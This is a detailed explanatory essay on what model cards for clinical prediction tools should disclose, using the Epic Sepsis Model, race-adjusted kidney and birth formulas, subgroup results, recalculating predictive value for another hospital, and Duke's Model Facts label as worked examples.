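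The team also found 183 cases in which the model identified a patient with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time. These were 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases, though news reports described them as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed. Comparing them with the number of alerts is more useful. About one in 38 flagged hospitalizations involved a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. In most of the 843 sepsis cases that the model caught, clinicians had given timely antibiotics without it.

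*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports Epic's reply. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that a hospital should choose a higher one for attending physicians and nurses. It cited the 183 patients as evidence in the model's favor, and said that customers had "complete transparency" into the model.

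The argument about the threshold has some force against the figure of 6,971 alerts, but not against the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of cases, and the threshold of six was within Epic's recommended range of five to eight. The disagreement over definitions is harder to settle. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. The University of Michigan article reports that the researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but found a definition based only on billing codes imprecise and of little clinical use.

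#### The test before treatment

The 2021 study evaluated predictions made up to the time a patient met the criteria for sepsis. By then a doctor may have been treating the patient for hours. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) therefore moved the cutoff back to the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which it treated as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria. The study covered 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and again used a threshold of 6.

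| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. Among the single cutoffs, the blood culture order made the biggest difference. Counting only scores from before that order gave an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.61 for scores from before the fluids. Doctors order cultures when their suspicion is already strong. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, is quoted as saying that some of the data the model relies on "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

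The inputs probably explain only part of the decline. The record also contains less early in a stay, with a median of 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues checked this with their own simple model, which used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, so current orders could not influence it. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. On this rough comparison, more than half of Epic's decline came from the difficulty of predicting early, and the rest may have come from inputs that record what clinicians do. The study covers one medical center, and its claim about antibiotics is a hypothesis because nobody refitted Epic's model without them.

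Other hospitals obtained mixed results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median lead time of zero minutes. But in a randomized trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, patients whose doctors and pharmacists could see the model's warning received antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of the hospital. In 2024 Epic cited antibiotics given 40 minutes sooner and, from another hospital, a 44% reduction in the odds of death. Dutta and colleagues consider the second figure open to serious bias because it comes from a comparison of patients before and after the alert's introduction, with sepsis identified from billing codes.

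The MetroHealth trial is the stronger evidence, and it is compatible with Michigan's results. A score that only repeats a doctor's suspicion may still help if it brings in a pharmacist who gets the drug to the bedside faster. The benefit would then come from coordination. A card for such a tool should describe it as a prompt to complete care that a clinician has already begun, which is a much more modest claim than early detection.

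### What Epic changed in version 2

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021 and released it in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition, on the advice of doctors from leading health systems. According to corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the new version also relied less on antibiotic orders, and Epic now recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use.

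The change in inputs seems to have helped, but it came with a new type of model, a new definition and local training, so how much each contributed is unknown. Wong and colleagues compared both versions on the same patients at four health systems. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When the researchers moved the time cutoff back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2 still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases it detected, its median lead time over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

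In a similar check, Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the orders for cultures or antibiotics and report no loss under Sepsis-3. This offers little reassurance, because they had defined the onset of sepsis as the earlier of those two events, so the cutoff removed almost nothing. Only the cutoff at the lactate test could have made much difference, and there the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure of accuracy rose at the same time, which suggests that the mix of patients had also changed, so the drop doesn't prove that the model depends on clinicians' suspicion.

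Some dependence may well remain, because version 2 still uses medications and procedures as inputs. Its outcome also depends on clinicians' orders, so it leaves out untreated patients, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. The Sepsis-3 definition also marks onset late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read vignettes of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The median alert at Emory and MetroHealth came 1.9 and 4.2 hours before onset, after those clinicians would have wanted treatment to start. Eight vignettes can't represent all patients, though, and sepsis is easier to spot in a written case than on a busy ward.

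Hospitals have been slow to switch to version 2. Michigan switched only in November 2024, more than three years after its researchers published their criticism. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organizations still used version 1 and 95 used version 2. A card that says only "the Epic Sepsis Model" is therefore ambiguous, and a hospital that still runs version 1 should tell its staff that antibiotic orders raise the score.

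### Race and its proxies as inputs

Race is a social category that a patient reports or a clerk fills in, unlike a heart rate, which is a bodily measurement, or an order, which records a clinical decision. Developers included race in several widely used formulas because it improved the fit to past data.

Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The equation that most US laboratories adopted after 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. In the studies used to develop the equation, Black patients had higher creatinine on average than other patients with the same measured kidney function. US patients can start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient with an estimate of 18 before the multiplication got 20.9 after it and did not yet qualify, while a white patient of the same age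 and sex with the same creatinine level did.

Critics of the race term pointed to such delays. They also argued that "Black" covers people of very different ancestry and build, so an average difference between groups is a poor guide to an individual. Defenders replied that accuracy protects Black patients too. An underestimate can lead a doctor to withhold a drug, reduce a chemotherapy dose or turn down a willing kidney donor.

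A 2021 study developed a replacement equation without race and compared its errors with those of the old one. The old equation had overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. Deleting the race term led to an underestimate of 7.1 units in Black participants. Refitting the equation without race halved that underestimate to 3.6 but overestimated kidney function in everyone else by 3.9. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, narrowed the gap between the groups. A task force of US kidney specialists recommended the refitted equation that year, along with wider use of cystatin C. The national transplant network later barred race-based estimates and had hospitals correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom those estimates had delayed.

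The second formula estimates the chance that a woman who has had a cesarean section can give birth vaginally next time. The 2007 version subtracted 0.671 from the log-odds if she was African American and 0.680 if she was Hispanic. For a woman of 30 with a body mass index of 25, no earlier vaginal birth and no recurring reason for a cesarean, the predicted chance was 75% if she was white and 60% if she was African American. Critics feared that doctors would steer Black and Hispanic women toward repeat surgery, and that the data reflected how hospitals had treated these women. Here too there is a case for keeping race and ethnicity in the formula, because an overly optimistic estimate exposes a woman to the risk of emergency surgery during labor, which is more dangerous than a planned operation.

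In 2021 the developers published a version without race and ethnicity. It added treatment for chronic high blood pressure as an input and had an AUROC of about 0.75, the same as before. Removing race and ethnicity from this formula therefore caused little measurable loss of overall accuracy. High blood pressure is more common among Black women in the United States, so the new input may carry some of the information that race did. But the new input has a plausible medical connection to the outcome, and a doctor can verify it in the individual patient.

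These cases support removing race where a direct measurement can replace it, but they also show that removing it without refitting the model can cause harm. If a developer keeps race, the card should state who recorded it and in what categories, what it is meant to represent, and how the model performs for each group with and without it. This information is useful regardless of what the law requires of tools that use race or sex.

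Model cards should also disclose inputs that can act as proxies for race. Insurance type, home address and preferred language can reveal race to some extent. Earlier use of care, one of the input categories in version 2 of Epic's model, can too, because people with poor access to doctors have less information in their records. The statement "does not use race" may therefore be true but still mislead readers, unless the card shows results by group alongside it.

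### Models that read images or free text

For a model that uses images such as X-rays, the developer can describe the type of scan, the views, the makes of machine, the processing, and any other data that accompany the image. A list of the millions of pixels would be useless. For a model that uses clinical notes, the developer can describe which documents it includes, who writes them, how far back they go, and what is cut off when a record is too long.

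Descriptions like these don't show which part of the picture or text the model has learned to use, and here too it may rely on signs of treatment. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed in 2020 that most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs in a large public collection showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A model trained on the collection did much worse on patients without a drain, who are the patients it would need to find. Race can also influence predictions in this way. Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, although human experts could not.

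The risk that a model will only tell clinicians what they already suspect is clearest when its inputs include free text. Dutta and colleagues mention newer sepsis models that use language models to extract the "suspicion of infection" from clinicians' notes, and suggest that this could improve performance. It probably would, but a doctor who has written "likely septic" in a note doesn't need an alert based on that note.

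For a model that uses images or free text, the best substitute for an input list is a removal test. The developer removes one source of information at a time and reports how performance changes. For example, the developer might mask chest drains in the images, leave out the doctors' notes, or include only the notes written before the first order. The card can then give the result in a sentence, such as "Without doctors' notes, the model finds 45% of cases instead of 70%" (invented figures). This gives readers roughly the information that grouped permutation importance would provide for a model with ordinary variables. A heat map of the image explains one patient's result, so it belongs with the per-patient explanations.

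### Trade secrets and long lists

Developers have reasons to keep inputs private. A competitor with Epic's input list could skip some of the work of choosing variables, and one with the full formula could copy the product. Epic addresses this by opening its documentation to customers.

That arrangement leaves out most independent researchers and anyone comparing products before a purchase. It also does not guarantee that customers will notice a problem. Epic says its customers could see everything in version 1, yet hundreds of hospitals used the model, and the criticism that led up to version 2 came from published tests.

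The case for secrecy is also much weaker for input names than for weights. A competitor who knows that a sepsis model uses heart rate and white cell count learns very little and would still need patient records to train a model. Epic's nursing director described the main input categories of version 1 in an interview that Epic (2021) promoted on its website. A reasonable compromise would be to publish every input's name, labeled as state or action, and to show the weights or the model itself to customers and independent testers under a confidentiality agreement.

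Publishing only the categories of input variables would protect more, but it would hide the details readers need. "Medication orders", for example, covers both vitamins and antibiotics. The Michigan researchers were concerned about one kind of entry in that category, and a clinician who saw only the heading could easily have missed it.

Length is a better objection than secrecy. A clinician who gets lost among unfamiliar dataset details, as an orthopedic doctor told Sheng and colleagues, will not do better with 66 variables and their time windows. Most inputs, though, are vital signs and laboratory values that clinicians use every day and can take in as a group. The one-page card can summarize those in a line and spend its space on the inputs that record clinicians' actions, each by name. For the invented model, with its alert threshold of 15%, the entry could read:

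The model uses heart rate, lactate and antibiotic orders. Its inputs do not include the patient's appearance, notes or scans. Ordering antibiotics raises the score, so an alert just after the order may reflect the order and not a change in the patient.

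## Describing the patients the model was developed and tested on

Suppose a woman on a maternity ward develops a fever two days after giving birth, and the sepsis score in her chart stays low. Her doctor needs to know how well the score works in patients like her. Dutta and colleagues tested the model on 198,494 hospital encounters, but they excluded women who went straight from the emergency department to labor and delivery, and only one case of sepsis occurred in the 1,397 obstetric admissions they included. The doctor therefore can't learn from this study how often the model misses sepsis after childbirth, and a card that gave only the total number of encounters would omit this limitation.

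The clinicians in the Dutch interviews wanted to make this kind of comparison more than anything else. They can do so only if the card describes both the development population and the patients in each later test, because the performance figures come from those tests.

### What to record about the patients

Two published lists cover most of what a developer should write. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out the 27-item checklist that some of the Dutch participants had liked for background. The checklist includes the data sources, dates, sites, eligibility rules, outcome definition, numbers of patients with and without the outcome, and amount of missing data. It also includes any differences between the development data and the test data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents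 the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, which focus more on people absent from the data. They cover which groups are missing and why, and how many people have "unknown" or "other" recorded for attributes such as ethnicity.

The study by Dutta and colleagues reports enough to fill in most of this for its test population.

| Item | Entry | What the reader can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Two large academic hospitals, five community hospitals, two small "critical access" hospitals | Is my hospital like any of these? |
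| Dates | Test: March to August 2024. Local training: January to May 2023 | Has care changed since then? |
| Setting | Emergency departments, wards and intensive care; 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission | Do I see the same mix? |
| Left out | Under-18s, stays under an hour, endoscopy visits, direct psychiatric admissions, emergency visits that led straight to labor and delivery | Is my patient in one of these groups? |
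| Outcome | Sepsis-3, in 5,832 encounters (2.9%) | Do we define and count sepsis this way? |
| Age and sex | Median age 55, with the middle half from 36 to 71; 55% female | Is my patient unusually young or old for this group? |
| Race and ethnicity | 70% White, 12% Black, 3% Asian, 1% multiracial or other, 14% unknown; 16% Hispanic | How many patients like mine were there? |

The dates of the patient data are easy to overlook. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of models that predict whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth. European clinics have moved towards transferring fewer embryos at a time and freezing more of them, so a model built on older records may now give inaccurate probabilities. The season can matter too. Wong and colleagues tested the sepsis model at Emory Healthcare only in August and September, so the results don't cover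 winter, when respiratory infections are most common.

Both lists come from rounds of voting by experts. For TRIPOD+AI, 170 people completed the first survey and 200 the second. STANDING Together began with 194 voters, but only 71 voted in the third and last online round, and about a fifth of the participants were health professionals. In those rounds, the organizers would drop an item only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and no item met that threshold. The lists are a good guide to what specialists think a developer should disclose, but neither project tested whether clinicians make better decisions when they have this information.

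### How entry rules and definitions change the results

The rules for including patients in a study can matter more than its size. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.89 for all encounters, but only 0.75 for the 43,247 patients whom the emergency department admitted to the hospital. Most of the other patients went home. A model can fairly easily rank a patient with sepsis above someone who is well enough to go home, and such pairs raise the overall AUROC. A doctor on the wards never sees the patients who went home, so the 0.75 is the more relevant figure for that doctor.

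The definition of the outcome has a similar effect. The same team applied three definitions of sepsis to the same patients and the same scores:

| Definition | Main use | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by US hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

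A vendor could quote 0.94 for a model and a critic 0.85, and both would be right if they defined the outcome differently. The card should therefore define the outcome in full, including when the condition counts as having started. Collins and colleagues also ask whether staff assessed the outcome in the same way for all social groups.

Sometimes the recorded outcome is a poor substitute for the one people care about. Alderman and colleagues describe an algorithm that was meant to find patients who needed extra care but instead predicted the cost of their care. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than their illnesses required, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. To spot this problem, a reader would have needed the line "outcome: cost of care in the following year". A list of the training patients' races would not have revealed it, since Black patients could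 have been present in the right numbers.

### Counts and results for each group

Counts of patients by age, sex and ethnicity don't show how well the model works for each group, so the card needs to report those results separately. Alderman and colleagues mention a model for detecting kidney injury that performed worse in women because of a sex imbalance in its training data. They recommend that developers name in advance the groups for which a model might perform worse, report results for each, and then search the remaining groups for unexpected problems.

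Every such result needs a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If a model finds 16 of 20 sepsis cases in a small group, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. If it finds 400 of 500, the sensitivity is still 80%, but the interval is only 76% to 83%. The width of the interval depends on the number of patients with sepsis, which may be very small even in a group with thousands of healthy members.

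Some of the group results in the study by Dutta and colleagues, under Sepsis-3, show this:

| Group | Encounters | Sepsis cases | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 138,082 | 4,520 | 0.88 (0.88–0.89) |
| Black | 23,709 | 495 | 0.92 (0.90–0.93) |
| Asian | 6,940 | 209 | 0.91 (0.89–0.92) |
| Multiracial or other | 2,268 | 36 | 0.90 (0.85–0.94) |
| Race unknown | 27,495 | 572 | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) |
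| Obstetric admissions | 1,397 | 1 | 0.80 (0.78–0.81) |

The interval in the last row is misleadingly narrow. It is as narrow as the one for Black patients, who had 495 cases, but it is based on a single woman with sepsis. The team calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of the encounters. With only one case of sepsis, every sample that can produce a result includes the same woman, so the interval reflects only the differences among the women without sepsis. Under the Adult Sepsis Event definition there was also one case, and the AUROC was 0.04, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.05. A card that left out the number of cases would make both figures look precise. It would be better to print "one case, too few to judge".

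The row for unknown race contains more encounters than the row for Black patients. If many of the patients in the unknown row were Black or Asian, the figures for those groups leave out a large share of their patients. The "Other" category combines several groups, which hides the results for each one. In the study by Wong and colleagues, it includes American Indian, Middle Eastern, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients, among others, and the whole category had seven cases of sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland.

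The AUROC was higher for Black patients than for White patients, but the alert doesn't necessarily miss fewer of them, because the AUROC covers all thresholds and a hospital uses only one. A card should also give each group's sensitivity and positive predictive value at that threshold.

### Redoing the calculation for another hospital

Positive predictive value depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition (or develop it during their stay, as with sepsis). Wong and colleagues found that sepsis occurred in 7.1% of encounters at Oregon Health & Science University and 2.2% at MetroHealth. For example, a model with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity could be applied to 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals, one with a prevalence near 2.2% and the other near 7.1%.

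| Step | Prevalence 7% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1,000 × 0.07 = 70 | 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 |
| True alerts (80% of them) | 70 × 0.80 = 56 | 20 × 0.80 = 16 |
| Missed cases | 14 | 4 |
| Patients without sepsis | 930 | 980 |
| False alerts (15% of them) | 930 × 0.15 ≈ 140 | 980 × 0.15 = 147 |
| All alerts | about 196 | 163 |
| Positive predictive value | 56 / 196 ≈ 29% | 16 / 163 ≈ 10% |

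The model has the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals, but more than one in four flagged patients would have sepsis at the first, compared with one in ten at the second. The second hospital would have 40 fewer true alerts. It would have about as many false alerts as the first, because most patients at both hospitals don't have sepsis.

As a formula:

> positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

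Applied to the Boston-area test by Tuttle and colleagues, the formula gives back the positive predictive value of 14.5% that they reported.

To let a reader repeat this calculation, a card must state the sensitivity and specificity at a named threshold, the prevalence in the test, the definition of the condition, and whether the test counted patients, hospital stays or individual scores. The reader then needs to add only the local prevalence. If the card omits the specificity but gives the positive predictive value, the reader can calculate the specificity from that value, the sensitivity and the test prevalence. In the first hospital, 56 true alerts make up 29% of about 193 alerts, so about 137 were false. That is 15% of the 930 patients without sepsis, which gives a specificity of about 85%. A reader can't do either calculation if the card gives only an AUROC and a positive predictive value.

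The local prevalence should be based on the same definition of sepsis as the card. A quality department at a hospital like those in the study by Dutta and colleagues would have a figure of 1.2% on file, because it counts sepsis by SEP-1. If the card uses Sepsis-3, the right figure is 2.9%. For the model above, a prevalence of 1.2% would give a positive predictive value of 6%, while 2.9% would give 14%.

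The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across hospitals. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating them as stable but grants that they can shift with the population. At a sensitivity of 60%, the sepsis model's specificity was 83% at the University of Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had entered Michigan's figures and its own prevalence into the formula, it would have expected a positive predictive value of 6%, but the actual value was 20%. The formula therefore gives a first estimate, which is useful for deciding whether a product is worth validating locally.

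### Why demographic resemblance is not enough

The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues also show that patients' age and race can indicate little about how well a model performs. The sepsis prevalence in this table excludes patients who met the criteria before the model could give a reliable score.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 52 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
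| White | 73% | 79% | 24% | 47% |
| Black | 15% | 5% | 66% | 43% |
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Specificity at 60% sensitivity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Michigan's and Oregon's patients were the most similar by race, and both hospitals are large academic centers, yet an alert was twice as likely to be right at Oregon as at Michigan. Oregon and Emory had almost the same positive predictive value, although two thirds of Emory's patients were Black and only 5% of Oregon's were. Each hospital had tuned the model to its own past data, so the four hospitals did not test identical versions. If anything, the tuning should have made the results more alike.

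Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches the hospital. Michigan and Oregon treat more complicated patients, who more often develop sepsis during a long stay. Laboratory turnaround time for blood counts may also have mattered. A table of ages and ethnic groups shows none of this, but a card could easily include the share of cases that began in the emergency department.

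**Care practices** differ between hospitals for reasons that have little to do with patients' needs. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* summarizes research showing that rates of surgical procedures vary four- to eightfold across 306 US regions. A model trained where doctors often test lactate would have more missing values in a hospital where they seldom order it. Even within one hospital, an input can be less useful in some departments than in others. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95% of the clinical variables it examined were statistically significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% were in intensive care. The size of the gap is uncertain, since significance depends partly on how many patients each department had.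 Lactate was the only variable with a significant association in all nine departments.

Recording habits affect which patients get into the data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients with severe disease, the second-sickest group compared, had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients and medication orders on nearly seven times as many.

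These are classes 4 and 1 on the scale anesthesiologists use to grade patients' health, on which class 5 means close to death. A developer who includes only patients with "sufficient data" therefore ends up with a sicker population than the hospital's patients as a whole, and the card should state any such rule.

Reviews of tests on outside data suggest how much performance models can lose on new patients. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* found that only a third of the studies it covered had tested their model on independent data, and that the AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 when they did. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* found a smaller drop than expected, but warns that the AUROC can conceal a larger loss. In a 2019 sepsis competition, the models' AUROC fell only slightly at a new hospital, but their score for timely warnings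 was worse there than if they had made no predictions.

### Good ranking with the wrong risks

A model can also rank patients well at a new site and still give them the wrong risks. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two models that estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on two million people in the United Kingdom. The models' AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, they would treat 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using QRISK2, and 206 using NICE Framingham. A reader who saw only the AUROCs would slightly prefer NICE Framingham, even though using it would lead to nearly twice as many of these men being treated.

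Differences in prevalence are a common cause. A model from a hospital where a disease is frequent tends to overestimate the risk where it is rarer, but there are exceptions. Another model in the same article came from 18 European and American centers where 31% of patients had blocked coronary arteries. It overestimated the risk in Innsbruck, even though the figure there was higher, at 44%. A card should therefore show the average predicted risk next to the observed rate for each test site. A full calibration curve needs more data, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without.

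A modest AUROC also does not show that the predicted risks are wrong. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) gave 100,000 simulated people risks that were exactly right. When most of those risks lay near the middle of the range, the AUROC was only 0.67. Developers nevertheless tend to report the AUROC and, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, leave out calibration more often than any other measure of performance.

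### SMART and the coded cohort

Each hospital has to guess which of its patients fit a written description such as "adults with chronic lung disease". *SMART*, the 2026 template, describes patients in OMOP codes instead, so a computer can search for them. OMOP gives every diagnosis, drug and test a number and arranges the numbers in a hierarchy, with narrower diagnoses beneath broader ones. A hospital that has converted its records to OMOP has already translated its local codes into these numbers.

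The template's example is a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) over the next 12 months. Its card defines the development population as patients aged at least 40 with at least one record of concept 255573 (COPD), or a diagnosis classified under it, and at least 12 months of earlier records. Another hospital could enter the same criteria into a search tool such as ATLAS, count its matching patients, and compare their ages and other illnesses with those on the card.

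The rest of the example is illustrative. The card lists 12,438 records from 2018 to 2023, all from one hospital network, and 12 inputs. It gives an AUROC of 0.78 and a calibration error of 0.03, both marked "claimed". Separate fields for validated results hold placeholders and the word "pending", so a reader can see at once that no one has confirmed the developer's figures. The card also calls for a new validation if prevalence shifts by more than 10% or the AUROC drops below 0.72.

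A cohort selected by COPD code can include people who do not have COPD. *Development and validation of a generalisable machine learning algorithm* calls diagnostic codes unreliable markers of interstitial lung disease, a different group of lung conditions, and codes for COPD may be more or less reliable. Requiring 12 months of records excludes newcomers and may exclude people who rarely see a doctor. In its comparison with other formats, *SMART* rates its documentation of results by group as only partial, so a developer would have to add a table of cases and confidence intervals.

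The evaluation of *SMART* had little to do with clinical use. The researchers collected 420 paragraphs containing words such as "must" or "should" from EU law, US regulatory documents and TRIPOD+AI, then used software, including two language models, to extract who has to do what. After merging duplicates and setting aside unclear items, they had 98 provisions. They assigned 72 to parts of *SMART*, and the other 26 fell outside its scope. Because they made the assignments using their own lookup table, the 72 provisions show what they designed the template to hold and aren't an independent check of its coverage.

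The researchers then filled in example cards and tested the system that records each card's history on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can secretly rewrite. Across 748 successful transactions, each account carried out only the steps its role allowed. They also tried five attacks by an insider with special privileges. The system blocked four, and the fifth left a public trace. These results support the claim that a hospital could detect a secret change to a published card. No clinician read a card during the evaluation, and no second hospital ran the COPD search on its own patients. *SMART* also does not independently check results that a developer enters as validated, and the researchers leave this for future work.

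## Stating when the model should and should not be used

Even if a hospital's patients match the description on a model card, the hospital can still use the score for the wrong decision. A team at Duke University nearly made this mistake with a model that estimates, on admission, a patient's risk of dying in the hospital. The team meant the score to prompt early talks about the goals of care and early referral to palliative care specialists. The model had performed well on past records, at outside hospitals and in live use. During a discussion of the workflow, someone asked whether they could also use it to decide who should go to intensive care. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) recall in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts* that the danger was not obvious at first.

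A model card has to name the decision the score is for, as a 2015 study from Microsoft Research made clear. The study described a model that predicted death from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the score to choose patients for less intensive care would have withdrawn the treatment that made the asthma patients' risk low. The Duke model had the same limitation. It predicted who would die under the hospital's normal care, not who would benefit from an intensive care bed. Neither a list of inputs nor a table of patients would have revealed this limitation.

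### What a statement of use should settle

A nurse can't act on an intended-use statement such as "for the early detection of sepsis in adults." The table below breaks the statement into parts for a hospital that runs version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at a threshold of 25. The time limits and the rules on who calls whom are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults in the emergency department and on the wards, except women in labor or just after childbirth |
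| User | The patient's nurse and the doctor on duty |
| Moment | From the return of the first blood count until someone starts treatment for sepsis |
| Decision | Whether to examine this patient for sepsis now |
| Score of 25 or more | Repeat the vital signs and call the doctor within 30 minutes |
| Score below 25 | Continue the usual checks, and call the doctor about any patient who worries you: the model misses nearly 4 in 10 cases |
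| Never on the score alone | Starting or withholding antibiotics, moving a patient into or out of intensive care, sending a patient home |
| Ignore the score if | The blood count is missing, the score is over an hour old, or the patient already has a diagnosis of sepsis |

Developers tend to forget the row on low scores. Most patients have a low score most of the time, and a nurse who takes a low score to mean "no sepsis" may wait longer to act than if there had been no score.

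The last row covers cases in which the displayed score is no longer meaningful. A model that predicts the onset of sepsis no longer applies once the patient has sepsis, though the software may keep producing scores. Scores can also freeze, and a frozen score looks the same on screen as a stable patient's score. During the six-month pilot of Duke's sepsis tool, the system ran 99.34% of the time, with about 29 hours of downtime, and on one occasion the data stopped updating.

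A score can also become unreliable in a new setting, including another hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's performance varied across nine hospitals.

For each excluded use, the card should state whether the model failed when tested for that use or has not been tested for it. A doctor with good reason to look at the score anyway might reasonably do so if the model is untested, but not if it failed.

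### Duke's Model Facts label

Shortly after the question about intensive care, developers, clinicians and regulatory experts at Duke designed the Model Facts label. The one-page label is for clinicians who make decisions with a model's help, and its layout imitates the labels on food, drugs and medical devices. It has seven main parts: the model's name, locale and version; a summary; the mechanism; validation and performance; uses and directions; warnings; and other information.

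The published example covers Sepsis Watch, which Duke University Hospital introduced in November 2018. The table goes through the label line by line, using details of the tool from *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) and *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*.

| Line | Sepsis Watch |
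|---|---|
| Outcome | Sepsis within the next 4 hours, by criteria that Duke aligned with US quality reporting |
| Output | A risk between 0 and 1 |
| Target population | Adults who come to the emergency department, until they die, go home or enter intensive care |
| Time of prediction | Every hour |
| Input data source | The electronic health record, using values that a nurse has verified |
| Input data type | Demographics, details of the visit, earlier illnesses, laboratory results, vital signs, medications given |
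| Training data | 42,000 hospital stays at Duke, with 32 million data points |
| Model type | A recurrent neural network, which suits measurements that arrive over time |
| Validation and performance | Results on Duke's own patients, with links to publications |
| Uses and directions | A rapid response nurse reviews the patient and phones the emergency doctor |
| Warnings | Use only in settings where Duke has evaluated the model; not after a first episode of sepsis; not in intensive care without further evaluation; no automatic assignment of treatment |
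| Other information | The full definition of sepsis, and further publications |

Each warning has a reason that a clinician can understand. For example, Duke did not train the model to detect sepsis in intensive care. This exclusion matters because 468 (18%) of the 2,593 sepsis cases among adults who came to the emergency department between March and August 2018 were in intensive care.

The line on input types is weaker, because readers of the label cannot tell that the model uses clinicians' actions as inputs. "Medications given" includes antibiotics, and the model also uses whether someone has measured the patient's lactate. The developers included such actions deliberately, because their earlier work had shown that they improved performance. The omission may do little harm at Duke, where the alerts go to a rapid response nurse rather than the treating doctor.

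Sendak and colleagues also wanted each hospital that adopts a model to write its own label, and a committee like those that oversee medicines to approve it. But they did not show that the label works, and said it needed "rigorous testing and evaluation" and was not ready for immediate adoption. They left open whether the label belongs in the health record, the software or an online registry, and how to inform a clinician who gets a text message without knowing it came from a model. Several randomized trials had tested the "Drug Facts" boxes they cite as a precedent, but those trials concerned drugs, not prediction models. They also note that researchers who study risk communication advise against relying on words alone.

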